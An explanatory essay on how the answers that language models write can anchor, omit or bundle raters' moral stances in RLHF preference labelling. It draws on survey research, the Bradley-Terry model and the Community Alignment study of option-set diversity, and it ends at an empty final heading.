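# Anchoring of raters by model-written options in preference comparisons

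## How preference labels are collected, and three ways the options can distort them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model after its first training on large amounts of text. A company or research team pays or recruits people, called raters, to compare answers that a model wrote. Developers then use the raters' recorded choices, called labels, to push the model toward the kind of answer the raters picked. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes RLHF as the dominant way of fine-tuning models on human preferences.

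Developers rely on comparisons because much of what they want from a model has no test. Lambert writes in *Lecture 8* of a course on the method that preferences are "what we reach for when there is no right answer". He adds that judging is far easier than writing, since people can reliably pick the better of two answers long before they could write it. Comparisons therefore save a lot of effort, but the rater only chooses between answers the model wrote, and on a moral question those answers include a moral position. A label may then reflect the answers on the screen as much as the rater's own view of the question.

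### From prompt to retrained model

A comparison starts with a prompt, the message a user sends to a chatbot. For example, a woman writes that she once promised her mother never to put her in a care home. She has been caring for her mother at home, is worn out, and asks what she should do.

The developer samples several answers to this prompt. A language model picks each next word partly at random, so it gives different answers on different runs. Developers can make the answers more varied by raising the temperature (the setting that controls how random the picks are) or by using several models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, gives a recipe with 50,000 to 100,000 prompts and four to eight answers to each, sampled at three temperatures and from more than one model, on the grounds that preferences between near-identical answers carry no information. It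 is hard to know how closely companies follow such recipes. Lambert calls the collection of preference data the most opaque part of the process, and very few developers release such data together with the method used to collect it.

The rater then sees an option set, the group of answers shown for one prompt, usually two to four. With two answers, the task is a pairwise comparison, in which the rater picks the better one. Suppose the first answer to the tired daughter is sensible and dry. It covers how caring can damage a carer's health, notes that circumstances have changed since the promise, and lists things to check when visiting a care home. The second opens with sympathy for her exhaustion, acknowledges the love behind the promise, and then gives the same advice. The answers differ in warmth but share a stance, meaning the moral position an answer takes as distinct from how well it reads.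 Both allow the daughter to put her own health first.

The rater thinks the daughter should keep the promise and bring in help at home. Neither answer gives that advice, so she picks the second one because it is kinder.

Some interfaces let raters do more than pick one answer. Lambert describes a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle, and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work that has no midpoint, so every rater must favor one answer. A tie button would not help this rater, who does not think the answers are equally good. Almost everyone reduces these ratings to one chosen and one rejected answer before training anyway.

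When several raters judge the same pair, the developer combines their choices, for instance by majority vote. The combined labels train a reward model, which scores new answers. Training adjusts its scores until the answers raters chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the difference between two scores into a probability that one answer is chosen over the other. Developers then fine-tune the language model to produce answers that score higher. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train on the choices directly, and Coyne holds that almost all of the same analysis applies to them.

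*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) presents RLHF as a loop of collecting comparisons, fitting a reward model and improving the language model. If the improved model writes the answers for the next round, any effect the first round of labels had on its moral advice will already be present in the options the next raters compare.

### Anchoring, framing effects and constructed preferences

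Psychologists have long known that the way a question is asked affects the answer. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for their own estimate. The median estimate was 25 among participants who started from 10, and 45 among those who started from 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Tversky and Kahneman called this anchoring, in which people adjust too little from a starting value.

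Anchoring here means the shift of a judgment toward something the person saw before or while judging. Applying the term to raters stretches it a little. People in the wheel-of-fortune experiment saw a number that everyone could tell was arbitrary, whereas a rater sees a paragraph of advice. The advice contains reasons, which might make its influence stronger and might also make some of that influence legitimate.

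A framing effect is a change in judgment caused by wording when the facts stay the same. *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) described a disease expected to kill 600 people and offered two programmes against it. When respondents read that 200 people "will be saved" under the safe programme, 72% of 152 chose it over a gamble with the same expected result. A second group of 155 read the equivalent statement that 400 people "will die" under the safe programme, and 22% chose it. The care-home question can also be framed in different ways, since one writer can describe the daughter as breaking a promise and another as arranging professional care.

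Both effects make more sense if preferences are often constructed, meaning that people form them while answering rather than retrieve them from memory. Slovic's 1995 review, *The Construction of Preference*, describes an experiment that he and Sarah Lichtenstein ran in a Las Vegas casino. Gamblers saw two bets. One gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and otherwise lost 24. The other gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and otherwise lost 5. Each bet is worth nine chips on average, and people chose the two about equally often. When they were later asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer one put a higher price on the other. Choosing seemed to draw attention to the odds and pricing to the prize, so which bet people favored depended on the question.

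Economists doubted this and tried to eliminate the reversals by raising the stakes, clarifying the instructions and having economists run the experiments instead of psychologists. According to Slovic, they succeeded only in market settings that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Raters who judge moral advice for a labelling company work under none of those conditions.

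There is some direct evidence that people do not hold firmly to their choices between model answers. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people recruited online compare pairs of AI answers and then justify each choice. On four trials per person, the justification page showed the rejected answer under a heading that presented it as the participant's pick. Participants caught 9% of the 200 swaps. One participant chose an answer that linked Lucifer to the planet Venus as the morning star, then saw the rejected answer, which called Lucifer itself a planet, and praised it as specific and accurate.

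This is a small, single-author preprint, so it is limited evidence. Participants had to recognise a text from memory instead of comparing texts side by side, and missing a swap does not prove that they would have chosen differently on another day. The choices also were not moral dilemmas. In earlier experiments that Wu reviews, which swapped people's own moral and political attitudes, participants caught between a third and a half of the swaps. Moral opinions therefore seem firmer than opinions about unfamiliar AI text, though participants still missed at least half of the swaps.

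In *Position*, a conference paper on whether raters' responses reflect genuine preferences, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined PRISM, a dataset of human scores for chatbot answers. They found 44 cases in which the same person scored an identical answer twice and the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100, with an average difference of 35. One rater scored a neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" 87 once and 54 another time. The paper reports that inconsistent scores on value-laden content mostly reflected constructed preferences, while those on generic content, such as a greeting, reflected no preference. This result is weaker than it sounds because the classification uses the content to tell the two categories apart. The scores were still unstable, which matters for any attempt to measure whether model answers influence a rater.

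### Omission, anchoring and bundling in the care-home case

The care-home label records that the rater chose the second answer and rejected the first. A rater who agrees with the advice in both answers and likes warmth would produce this label. So would a rater who still wants the promise kept, and one who wanted it kept until she read two fluent answers arguing against it. Telling these raters apart requires information that the label doesn't contain.

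Omission occurs when the options don't include the rater's own position. The rater correctly judges that the second answer is the better of the two, and her view of the promise doesn't change. The error comes later, if somebody reads the label as her opinion on what the daughter should do. To detect omission, a researcher can ask people what they would advise before they see any answers, and count how often their position is missing from the options raters receive. A more direct check is to add an answer that recommends keeping the promise with help at home, and see whether the rater switches to it.

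To measure anchoring, a researcher needs the rater's judgment from before and after she reads the answers. Suppose she first puts the duty to keep the promise at 80 on a scale of 0 to 100, and then at 60 after reading the two answers. This shift alone doesn't show anchoring, because the PRISM cases show that people can move this far with no new influence. The researcher therefore also needs a second group that gives the judgment twice and reads something unrelated in between. Anchoring would appear as extra movement toward the answers' stance in the group that read them. Counting how often raters' positions are missing from the options would not detect this, since a rater can move even when her original position is on the screen.

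A label given after reading the options might be better than one given before, since changing one's mind after reading a good argument is ordinary deliberation. If the aim is advice that people would endorse on reflection, the rater's unaided first reaction has no special authority. But the rater in this example made her second judgment after reading two arguments for leaving and none for staying. Developers who treat that judgment as an independent human check on the model's moral advice are partly checking the model against its own view.

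Bundling occurs when a rater chooses an answer for its quality and training also rewards its stance. Both answers in the original pair take the same stance, so choosing between them cannot show bundling in its pure form. If the first answer instead recommended keeping the promise and hiring help, in two curt, badly organised sentences, the rater might still pick the warm answer because she prefers how it treats the daughter. Her choice would then be recorded as favouring "put your health first" over "keep the promise", even though she believes the opposite. A single label invites this because, as Lambert explains, a reward model combines helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste into one number.

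To test for bundling, a researcher could vary stance and quality separately by writing a warm and a curt version of each of two stances and showing the four answers in different pairings. If the rater picks the warm answer whichever advice it contains, her choice follows quality, and her labels will favor whichever stance is better written. If she picks the promise-keeping answer even when it is curt and the other is warm, her label reflects her moral view. Most people would presumably give up some warmth for advice they agree with, and it would be useful to measure how much.

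### Why moral questions are the hard case

Whether any of this counts as distortion depends on what the labels are for. Coyne separates three roles for raters. They may extend the designers' judgments to cases the designers have no time for, supply evidence about a fact or about what a community believes, or have some authority to decide as representatives of the public. In the first role, the care-home rater's opinion about promises doesn't matter, because the designers wanted to know which answer was better by their standards. If warmth was the standard, she told them. In the third role, or when labels serve as evidence of what a community believes, a label that leaves out her position misrepresents her. Coyne finds all three roles in the literature, usually without anyone defending or even distinguishing them, so it is often unclear which kind of claim a set of labels is supposed to support.

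If the labels are meant to show what people think, the next problem is that moral questions have no answer key. Tversky and Kahneman gave two groups of high-school students five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. The first group's median estimate was 2,250 and the second's was 512, while the correct answer is 40,320. The error is visible both because the estimates are far from the correct answer and because the groups differ when they should not. The care-home question has no answer key, so the only way to detect a distortion is to show different answers to comparable groups or question the same rater twice. People doing routine labelling have no reason to do either.

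Most of the checks that developers use assume that there is a correct answer. One is the gold label, an answer that the designers supply in advance to test raters. This works for a factual question, but on the care-home prompt a gold label is just the designers' opinion, and the raters who pass are those who share it or can guess it. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that rating works tolerably well when everyone understands the criterion in the same way, people hold settled views, and the interface captures those views without distorting them. They think that many comparisons with clear quality differences meet these conditions. All three conditions can fail in a dispute about a promise to a parent.

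The other common check is agreement between raters. Coyne points out that it suits questions with an external standard, but not efforts to represent a population, whose members may simply disagree. In the care-home case, it can make the distortion worse. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends three raters per pair and discarding pairs with less than 70% agreement. Two out of three is 67%, so only unanimous pairs survive. Suppose one of the three raters wants the promise kept and the other two do not. If they see the original pair, in which both answers release the daughter, all three may well choose the warmer one, and the label enters the training data with perfect agreement. If they see an equally well-written pair in which one answer recommends keeping the promise, they split two to one, and the developer discards the comparison.

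## What a choice between model answers records

Agreement checks compare one rater's label with another's. The formula that turns labels into scores has a separate limit, which would remain even if all raters were careful and agreed with one another.

### What the Bradley-Terry formula can recover

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the formula in 1952 as a way of ranking things from paired comparisons. In RLHF it gives the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B as

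$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

where $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of the two answers. The right-hand side is the logistic function of the gap between the scores. A gap of zero gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 0.5 gives 62%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

Training picks the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The formula for that probability uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both changes no prediction. Labels comparing A with B can therefore determine how much higher A scores than B, but not whether either answer is good.

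Ruth, the rater from the care-home example, thinks the daughter should keep her promise and bring in help at home. Suppose she values the warm answer (A) at 1, the dry one (B) at 0.5, and the answer she wanted but wasn't offered at 3. Another rater, Paul, thinks the daughter should put her own health first. He values A at 3 and B at 2.5, since both contain the advice he would give. The gap between A and B is 0.5 for both raters, so each picks A with probability 0.62. If each judged a thousand pairs like this one, the developer would have about 620 votes for A from each of them. The developer could not tell from the votes that Ruth objects to the advice in every answer she read.

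More labels on A and B would not distinguish Ruth from Paul, but comparing A with a third answer, the promise-keeping one, would. Ruth would pick the promise-keeping answer 88% of the time, while Paul would pick it 8% of the time if he values it at 0.5. How often raters are in Ruth's position depends on how varied the model's answers are, which the next section covers.

The reward model will still score the promise-keeping answer, because it can score any text. But if no rater ever compared such an answer on this prompt, the score comes from whatever the model learned on other prompts, and it might or might not match what Ruth thinks. The labels also don't determine the overall level of the scores on each prompt. Adding ten points to every answer about the care home, and to no others, would not change any of the model's predictions. Developers therefore can't use low scores to find the prompts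 on which raters disliked every answer.

Even the 62% can be explained in more than one way. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe the standard set-up, which treats each label as a random draw from the whole population. Every rater might then lean slightly toward A, or 62% of raters might always choose A while the rest always choose B. They then add inattentive raters who pick at random. If 24% of the labels came from careful raters who all preferred A, and the other 76% were coin flips, A would again win 62% of the time. They propose monitoring how consistent each rater's choices are with that rater's other choices. That should help to find the coin-flippers, but Ruth and Paul would do equally well on such a check, since their choices between A and B have the same probabilities.

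Lambert traces the habit of fitting a single score to preferences back to a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1947, which shows that anyone whose preferences satisfy a few axioms chooses as if maximizing one number. Lambert thinks essentially none of the axioms hold in RLHF, because preferences drift, depend on context and can be circular when the answers are complex. The objection is fair, but Ruth's problem doesn't depend on it, because her preferences in the example are consistent and the labels still miss the one that matters most to her.

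### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

With more than two answers, each answer's probability is still its $e^{r}$ divided by the sum of $e^{r}$ over all the answers shown. If Ruth saw A, B and the promise-keeping answer together, she would pick them 11%, 7% and 82% of the time. A would still be 1.65 times as likely as B, as it was when she saw only those two. The ratio between two answers' probabilities stays the same whatever other answers are shown, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

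Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, argue that choices between texts don't behave this way, because a text can have many near-equivalents. Their example is a set of guesses at someone's favorite pet. If people are equally likely to prefer dogs and cats, "dog" and "cat" each get half of the choices. If "feline" is added with the same score, the formula gives each word a third. But the new word doesn't change anyone's favorite pet, so "dog" should still get half of the choices, with "cat" and "feline" splitting the other half.

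The mistake matters once a developer fits scores to such data. Suppose 60% of raters think the daughter may choose a care home and 40% want the promise kept, and each rater chooses among three answers, two that release her from the promise and one that doesn't. If the 60% split evenly, each releasing answer gets 30% of the votes and the promise-keeping answer gets 40%. The promise-keeping answer's fitted score is then higher by ln(4/3), or about 0.29, and a language model trained to get high scores will learn to give the minority's advice. With only one releasing answer, the votes would split 60 to 40 and the fitted scores would favor the majority's view.

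Xu and colleagues also work out when this happens. Let ζ be the probability that the language model writes an answer of the majority's kind, and let n be the number of answers per option set. Among the sets that contain both kinds, the average share of answers of the majority's kind is

$$F(\zeta) = \frac{\zeta - \zeta^{n}}{1 - \zeta^{n} - (1-\zeta)^{n}}$$

F is the average share of slots filled by the majority's preferred kind of answer, in sets that contain both kinds. If the share of raters in the majority is below F, training on enough data drives the model to the minority's kind of answer. If all the answers had equal scores, a stance that fills two thirds of the slots should get two thirds of the votes, so when it gets fewer, fitting lowers its score. In a pair containing both kinds, each fills half of the slots, so F is always 50% and the majority wins. With four answers and a model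 that gives the majority's kind 80% of the time, F is about 66%, and a 60% majority loses. Oddly, this error works against the stance that the model already prefers.

These results assume two kinds of raters, each indifferent between answers of the kind they like, which exaggerates the effect. Xu and colleagues also found the effect in a small experiment. They used one prompt, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?", with short answers from GPT-3.5 and more informative ones from GPT-4. GPT-4 also played the raters, looking for a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. A reward model trained on pairs picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test cases. When it was trained on sets of one short answer and three informative ones, accuracy fell below 50%. The models are old and the raters were simulated, but the arithmetic behind the effect doesn't depend on either.

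They suggest that developers might convert a choice among several answers into several pairs, but warn that this may have other flaws. The conversion doesn't fix the three-answer example. Out of 100 raters, 40 prefer the promise-keeping answer to both releasing answers, which gives it 80 wins, and 60 pick a releasing answer over it, which gives it 60 losses. The fitted gap is ln(80/60), the same wrong figure as before. Asking raters to rank all three answers would fix it, since the 60 who favor release would then place both releasing answers above the promise-keeping one.

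The usual practice of showing two answers avoids this failure, but a third answer can still change how those two rank if it appears in other pairs. Suppose 55 of 100 raters rank a care home first, a trial of respite care (short stays that give the carer a break) second and keeping the promise at home last. The other 45 rank respite care first, keeping the promise second and the care home last. The care home beats respite care by 55 to 45. If raters also compare each of these answers with keeping the promise, the care home wins by 55 to 45 and respite care wins by 100 to 0. When every pair gets the same number of comparisons, Bradley-Terry scores rank answers by total wins, so respite care comes first with 145 wins and the care home second with 110.

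*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports a reversal of this kind in a simulation. With two alternatives in the data, the RLHF-trained model almost always gave the majority's choice. With a third added, it almost always gave the other of the original two. The paper's proposed replacement for RLHF, a voting rule called a maximal lottery, kept to the majority's choice in both cases. This is not obviously better, since respite care in the example above is nobody's last choice. And no rule for combining votes can help Ruth if none of the pairs include her answer.

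Some training methods give distorted results even with pairs. Inclusive learning uses the language model's own probabilities as the scores, to reproduce the spread of opinion in a population. Xu and colleagues show that its output also depends on how many ways there are to phrase each view. In their example, 60% of people prefer one kind of message, which has 10 equivalent versions. The trained model produces that kind 60% of the time, as intended, if the other kind also has 10 versions, but only 13% of the time if the other kind has 100. Xu and colleagues expect the method to favor long messages, which have more paraphrases. On moral questions, it would presumably favor whichever stance takes longer to explain.

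In all of these cases, votes split between similar answers while each rater's opinion stays fixed. Raters may also judge an answer differently because of the answers shown beside it. This effect is psychological and belongs with the evidence on moral dilemmas.

### What survey researchers know about closed lists

Survey researchers have studied a problem much like Ruth's for decades by comparing closed questions, which offer a list of answers, with open questions, which people answer in their own words. A review of Howard Schuman's book *Method and Meaning in Polls and Surveys* on the political science site Good Authority describes a 1986 survey that asked about the most important event or change of the previous 50 years. Only 1% of respondents named the invention of the computer unprompted, but 30% chose it when it was on a list. *Other Problems with Polls*, part of an online psychology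 textbook, cites a case closer to moral judgment, in which Schuman and Stanley Presser asked what children most need to learn for life. When given a list, 61.5% of respondents chose "To think for themselves", but only 4.6% gave that answer to the open question.

Part of this gap is harmless. Someone can sincerely believe that the computer was the biggest change without thinking of it within a few seconds, and a list reminds people of things as well as restricting them. Similarly, a rater can sincerely prefer a good answer that she would never have come up with.

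For RLHF, the more worrying finding concerns people whose answer isn't on the list. Schuman thinks respondents almost always choose one of the alternatives they are given, even when the interviewer allows or encourages a different answer. A Census Bureau report on survey methods suggests this happens because people treat a questionnaire somewhat like a conversation and assume that whoever supplied the categories included at least one true answer. So adding "or name another" to a closed question probably recovers few of the positions missing from the list.

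Two polls about the arrest of the scholar Henry Louis Gates by a police officer, James Crowley, suggest what people do when a poll leaves out their preferred answer. In the poll that offered "both are to blame", 29% chose it and 11% blamed Crowley. In the poll that didn't, 10% gave that answer anyway and 25% blamed Crowley. Most of the people who would have blamed both men seem to have chosen another listed answer, and the second poll made Crowley's critics look more than twice as numerous as the first did. The polls may have differed in other ways, so the exact figures shouldn't be given much weight.

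How concretely an option states a position also matters. In January 2002 the Pew Research Center asked half of a sample whether President Bush should focus on domestic or foreign policy, and 34% said foreign policy. The other half saw "the war on terrorism" in place of foreign policy, and 52% chose it. Similarly, a rater who wants the promise kept might pass over an answer that only tells the daughter to honor it and choose one that sets out a week of visits from carers.

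Some critics worry that open questions measure how articulate people are. *What Do Open-Ended Questions Measure?* (Geer, 1988) found that almost everyone answers them, and that the few who do not answer seem uninterested in the particular question rather than unable to answer it. An experiment in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?* (Geer, 1991) found that, on balance, the answers do reflect people's important concerns. Closed questions became dominant mainly because open answers are harder and more expensive to code, and developers collect comparisons for roughly the same reason.

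Survey results carry over imperfectly to labelling. A survey respondent gives an opinion, whereas a rater judges which of two texts is better, so Ruth isn't misreporting anything when she picks A. But she is, if anything, more constrained than a respondent, who can interrupt an interviewer, while the interfaces Lambert describes ask for a choice, a grade or a thumbs up or down.

Survey researchers also have more control over who writes the options. In *Comment on David Moore's "What Single Polls and Their Marginals Tell Us"*, Schuman (2012) recalls that a medical research society asked him to measure support for experiments on animals from pounds. He agreed on condition that an opponent of the practice help write the questionnaire. The two sides agreed on most of the wording, and on the two points where they couldn't agree, he gave each version to part of the sample. One difference in wording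 hardly mattered and the other clearly did. When one model writes every answer in an option set, nobody with an opposing view helps write them.

Schuman warns against both treating survey percentages as a literal picture of public opinion and dismissing them as worthless. He says he would pay attention to a single poll about bike lanes if it were the only evidence, but would object to anyone reporting its percentages simply as what the public thinks. That seems about right for preference labels too. The 62% for A is decent evidence of how raters compare A with B, but very weak evidence of what they think the daughter should do.

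### Ties, "both are bad", strength scales and separate ratings

Developers can let raters record more without changing the answers they see. Each way of doing this takes little effort, and the cases of Ruth and Paul make it easy to check what it adds.

A tie button lets raters report that the gap between two answers is small. Without one, people who see no difference have to pick at random, and their votes look like weak preferences. But Ruth and Paul have the same gap, so they would press the button equally often. A strength scale, running from "A is slightly better" to "A is much better", has the same limitation. It measures the gap more precisely than a bare choice does, but both raters would mark A as slightly better. A strong preference might at least show that something other than tone is at stake, as when only one answer keeps the promise. When both answers share a stance, there is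 no such difference for the scale to detect.

A "both are bad" button separates the two raters. If a rater presses it when both answers fall below 2 on her own scale, Ruth would press it and Paul wouldn't. In effect, the button adds a fixed point that the Bradley-Terry formula lacks. It is probably the best of the easy fixes for the effort, since it takes one extra click. It doesn't record what Ruth wanted instead, or whether she objected to the advice, the tone or a factual error.

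The standard loss needs one chosen and one rejected answer, so the simplest way to handle a "both are bad" vote is to drop it. If 40 of 100 raters share Ruth's view and 60 share Paul's, that leaves 60 labels, all from people who agree with the advice. The developer no longer misreads Ruth's label as support, but her view is still missing, and the raters look more unanimous than they were. The developer could instead use a training method that accepts a separate good or bad mark for each answer. Lambert mentions one such method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels. Marks against both answers could then push the model away from that advice, though they wouldn't show it what to write instead.

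The number of raters who press such a button is also hard to interpret. Schuman cites his experiments with Presser, in which the share of "don't know" answers depended on how far the question encouraged, discouraged or ruled out that reply. The Gates polls show a similar sensitivity. So if only 3% of raters pressed "both are bad", the other 97% were not necessarily content. The instructions might have discouraged them from pressing it, or raters paid by the task might have learned that a quick choice causes less trouble. A developer could check by giving two comparable groups different instructions and comparing the rates.

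Separate ratings recover the most information. If raters score each answer from 1 to 10 before choosing, Ruth might give A a 3 and B a 2, while Paul gives them an 8 and a 7. The scores show the level as well as the gap, so a developer could look for prompts on which some raters marked every answer low. But people use scales differently, so one person's 3 can be another's 5. Individual raters are also inconsistent, as the PRISM scores showed. Averaging over many raters and prompts would reduce this noise but do little for a single contested question that three people rated.

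A single rating also mixes stance with quality, so a 3 could mean bad advice or bad prose. Asking raters to score the advice and the writing separately would help. It would also give some warning of bundling, since a rater who scores the writing high and the advice low but still chooses the answer has shown that the writing decided her choice. Raters might not separate the two very well, though, because good writing makes advice sound better.

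Ratings are only useful if they reach the training step, and developers mostly train on the choices alone. Some datasets use ratings to pair a higher-rated answer with a lower-rated one, but that turns Ruth's 3 and 2 and Paul's 8 and 7 back into the same label, A over B. To benefit from the extra information, a developer would have to use the low scores directly, for example by collecting new answers to the prompts whose answers scored low. If the same model writes the new answers, Ruth may well find that they release the daughter too. Having Ruth write her own answer would avoid this, but each label would cost more.

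## How narrow the range of model answers is, and what widens it

### The odds that a set contains a rare stance

Suppose that 4% of the answers a model writes to the care-home prompt advise the daughter to keep her promise and bring in help. If Ruth judges a pair of answers drawn independently, the chance that neither gives this advice is 0.96 × 0.96, or 92%, so she finds her own view in about 8% of pairs. For a stance that appears in a share $p$ of single answers, a set of $n$ answers contains it with probability

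$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

The chance is 15% with four answers and 28% with eight. A developer would need 17 answers for a 50% chance and 74 for a 95% chance, far more than anyone would read for one label.

The formula holds only if the model is equally likely to take the stance on every prompt. If the rate varies between prompts and 4% is the average, larger sets help less. In the extreme case, a model might always side with the promise on 4% of prompts and never on the rest. A set of four would then contain Ruth's view no more often than a single answer would.

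### The Community Alignment survey

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compares the choices of 15,000 people with the answers of 21 models to find out how narrow the models' answers are. The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as "What are some productivity hacks?" and "Help me talk to my mom." For each prompt, a Llama model from Meta wrote short answers from different perspectives, and the researchers kept two from opposite ends of a value dimension and one balanced answer. The fourth option was the same model's default answer, written without any instruction about values. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples of 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 prompts and picked a favorite from the four answers to each.

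The analysis uses two dimensions that political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values (religion, family ties, deference to authority) to secular-rational values (reason, individual autonomy). The other runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (tolerance, participation in decisions). Participants scored 1 for choosing the secular-rational or self-expression answer, 0.5 for the balanced one and 0 for the traditional or survival one. Each person's average scores on the two dimensions give their position on a square. In all five countries, people clustered around the middle, with substantial numbers in every quadrant.

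The models answered the same prompts in their own words, and OpenAI's GPT-4o judged which side of the balanced answer each response fell on. In English, almost all the models landed in the secular-rational and self-expression quadrant. Zhang and colleagues' headline figure, 41%, is the share of people who scored at or above the lowest model score on both axes. The other 59% scored below every model on at least one axis.

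They also measured how often a rater would see each kind of view. When a model wrote four answers independently, the set contained at least one traditional answer 15% of the time and at least one survival answer 30% of the time, averaged across models. By the formula above, these correspond to rates of about 4% and 8.5% for a single answer, so the 4% in Ruth's example is realistic for at least one kind of view. Raising the temperature did not reliably widen the range of values, since a reworded answer can express the same ones.

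The answers also varied with the language of the prompt. Models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and some moved toward traditional and survival answers in Hindi. The models date from around the start of 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

### How far to trust the 41%

People and models were scored differently, which affects the 41% figure but mostly doesn't affect the coverage figures. A person who always chose the balanced answer scored 0.5, but a model whose answers were always slightly more secular than the balanced one scored close to 1. This happened because the judge recorded a tie only when its two readings (one for each order of the answers) were exactly equal. A model with mild views could therefore appear in the corner of the square. The direction of the lean is probably real, but the distance between models and people is hard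 to interpret.

Some of the spread in human scores must also be noise, because each score rests on few choices. About 14 of each participant's 20 prompts concerned the two dimensions, or roughly seven per axis. The main analysis dropped every choice of the default answer, which Americans chose 61% of the time, so the average American had fewer than three choices left per axis. Someone choosing at random among the other three answers would average 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.25. Most participants presumably did read the answers, but random choosers would also form a cloud around the middle, with people in every quadrant.

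Zhang and colleagues excluded choices of the default answer from their scores because it usually fell on the secular-rational or self-expression side, which gave participants two options at that end and one at the other. The default was the most popular option in the United States, and people chose it 53% of the time in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, compared with 25% expected by chance. When the researchers put these choices back, the scores shifted toward self-expression, but a significant share of people in every country still preferred survival values, and the traditional axis stayed balanced. We can't tell from these data whether people liked the default for its values or because it was better written.

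The survey may also understate the range of human views, because participants chose from a closed list of answers that a model had written. Zhang and colleagues partly guarded against this with a pilot of about 200 people per country, in which participants could describe an alternative when no answer suited them and wrote their own preferred answers to four more prompts. The two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions stood out in what they wrote. This supports the choice of axes, although the pilot was small and unrepresentative.

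The judge's mistakes are less worrying. GPT-4o agreed with the researchers' labels on 80–91% of the curated answers, depending on language and axis. If it wrongly called one secular answer in ten traditional, at least 34% of the sets of four would appear to contain a traditional answer. The observed rate was 15%, so GPT-4o must rarely make this mistake, and the true share of sets with a traditional answer might be even lower.

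### Negatively correlated sampling

Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer in an option set makes similar answers less likely. In their simplest version, one model writes all four answers in a single response to the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." Unlike in independent sampling, the model can take its earlier answers into account as it writes the later ones. Coverage of traditional answers rose from 15% to 60% and coverage of survival answers from 30% to 53%, although the instruction mentions neither. With independent sampling, where each answer has a 4% chance of being traditional, reaching 60% coverage would take 23 answers.

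In one of their examples, four independent GPT-4o answers to the prompt "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" all opened with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. With the new instruction, one answer welcomed the chat, another suggested talking through the task, a third proposed starting for five minutes, and the last defended slowing down for its own sake. People could reasonably disagree about which is best. Two in five sets still contained no traditional answer.

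Zhang and colleagues then tested whether a model can learn anything from wider option sets. They used PRISM, the dataset in which Ghafouri and colleagues found unstable scores. PRISM is a demanding test of Zhang and colleagues' claim because its raters talked to chatbots about values and the first answers they saw came from 21 different models. The researchers kept the prompts and built three versions of the option sets: independent answers from a single Llama model, PRISM's original answers, and negatively correlated answers from the same Llama model. GPT-4o stood in for the raters and always picked the answer closest to a given value, like a rater with perfectly consistent taste. If a model trained on its choices can't learn even that taste, the options don't contain enough information.

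The table gives the results for the smaller of two Llama models, trained with direct preference optimization, a method that uses no reward model. Each figure is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o judged the trained model's answer closer to the target value than the original model's answer. A figure of 50% means that training did not bring the model's answers closer to the value.

| Target value | One model, independent answers | 21 models (PRISM's own answers) | One model, negatively correlated answers |
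|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

One model with a better instruction did better than 21 models sampled in the usual way. That makes sense if the 21 share a default stance, since adding more of them mostly repeats it. The widened sets of answers helped even with values that models already favor, because a choice between two equally secular answers, for example, gives no information about secular values, whatever the rater's own views.

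The usual method did not fail completely, though. Models trained on PRISM's original answers reached 60–65% for survival values under all three fine-tuning methods. Widening the answer sets also didn't always help. With only ten example choices in the prompt, the smaller model did worse on survival values with widened sets (43%) than with PRISM's answers (49%). And since GPT-4o both made the choices and graded the results, the experiment shows that models can learn GPT-4o's idea of a traditional answer, which may differ from that of traditional people.

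Zhang and colleagues then used the method to collect the Community Alignment dataset, which holds 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters. Raters were told to go by their own opinions and ignore what the company might want. This makes the data well suited to moral questions, but the instruction used to generate the ready-made prompts excluded politics, mental health and human rights. Contested subjects therefore come mainly from the raters' own prompts, which could concern religion, family or politics.

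The other reservation is that the answers in a widened set may still agree on what matters to the user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a reanalysis of the dataset, covers 3,144 English option sets in which the user had made a claim. In 67.8% of comparisons, the chosen and rejected answers agreed with the user to the same degree. This suggests that asking for diverse values seldom produces one answer that backs the user and another that objects. It doesn't show that the sets were narrow, because two answers can agree equally with a user and still recommend different things.

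### Default stances on moral dilemmas

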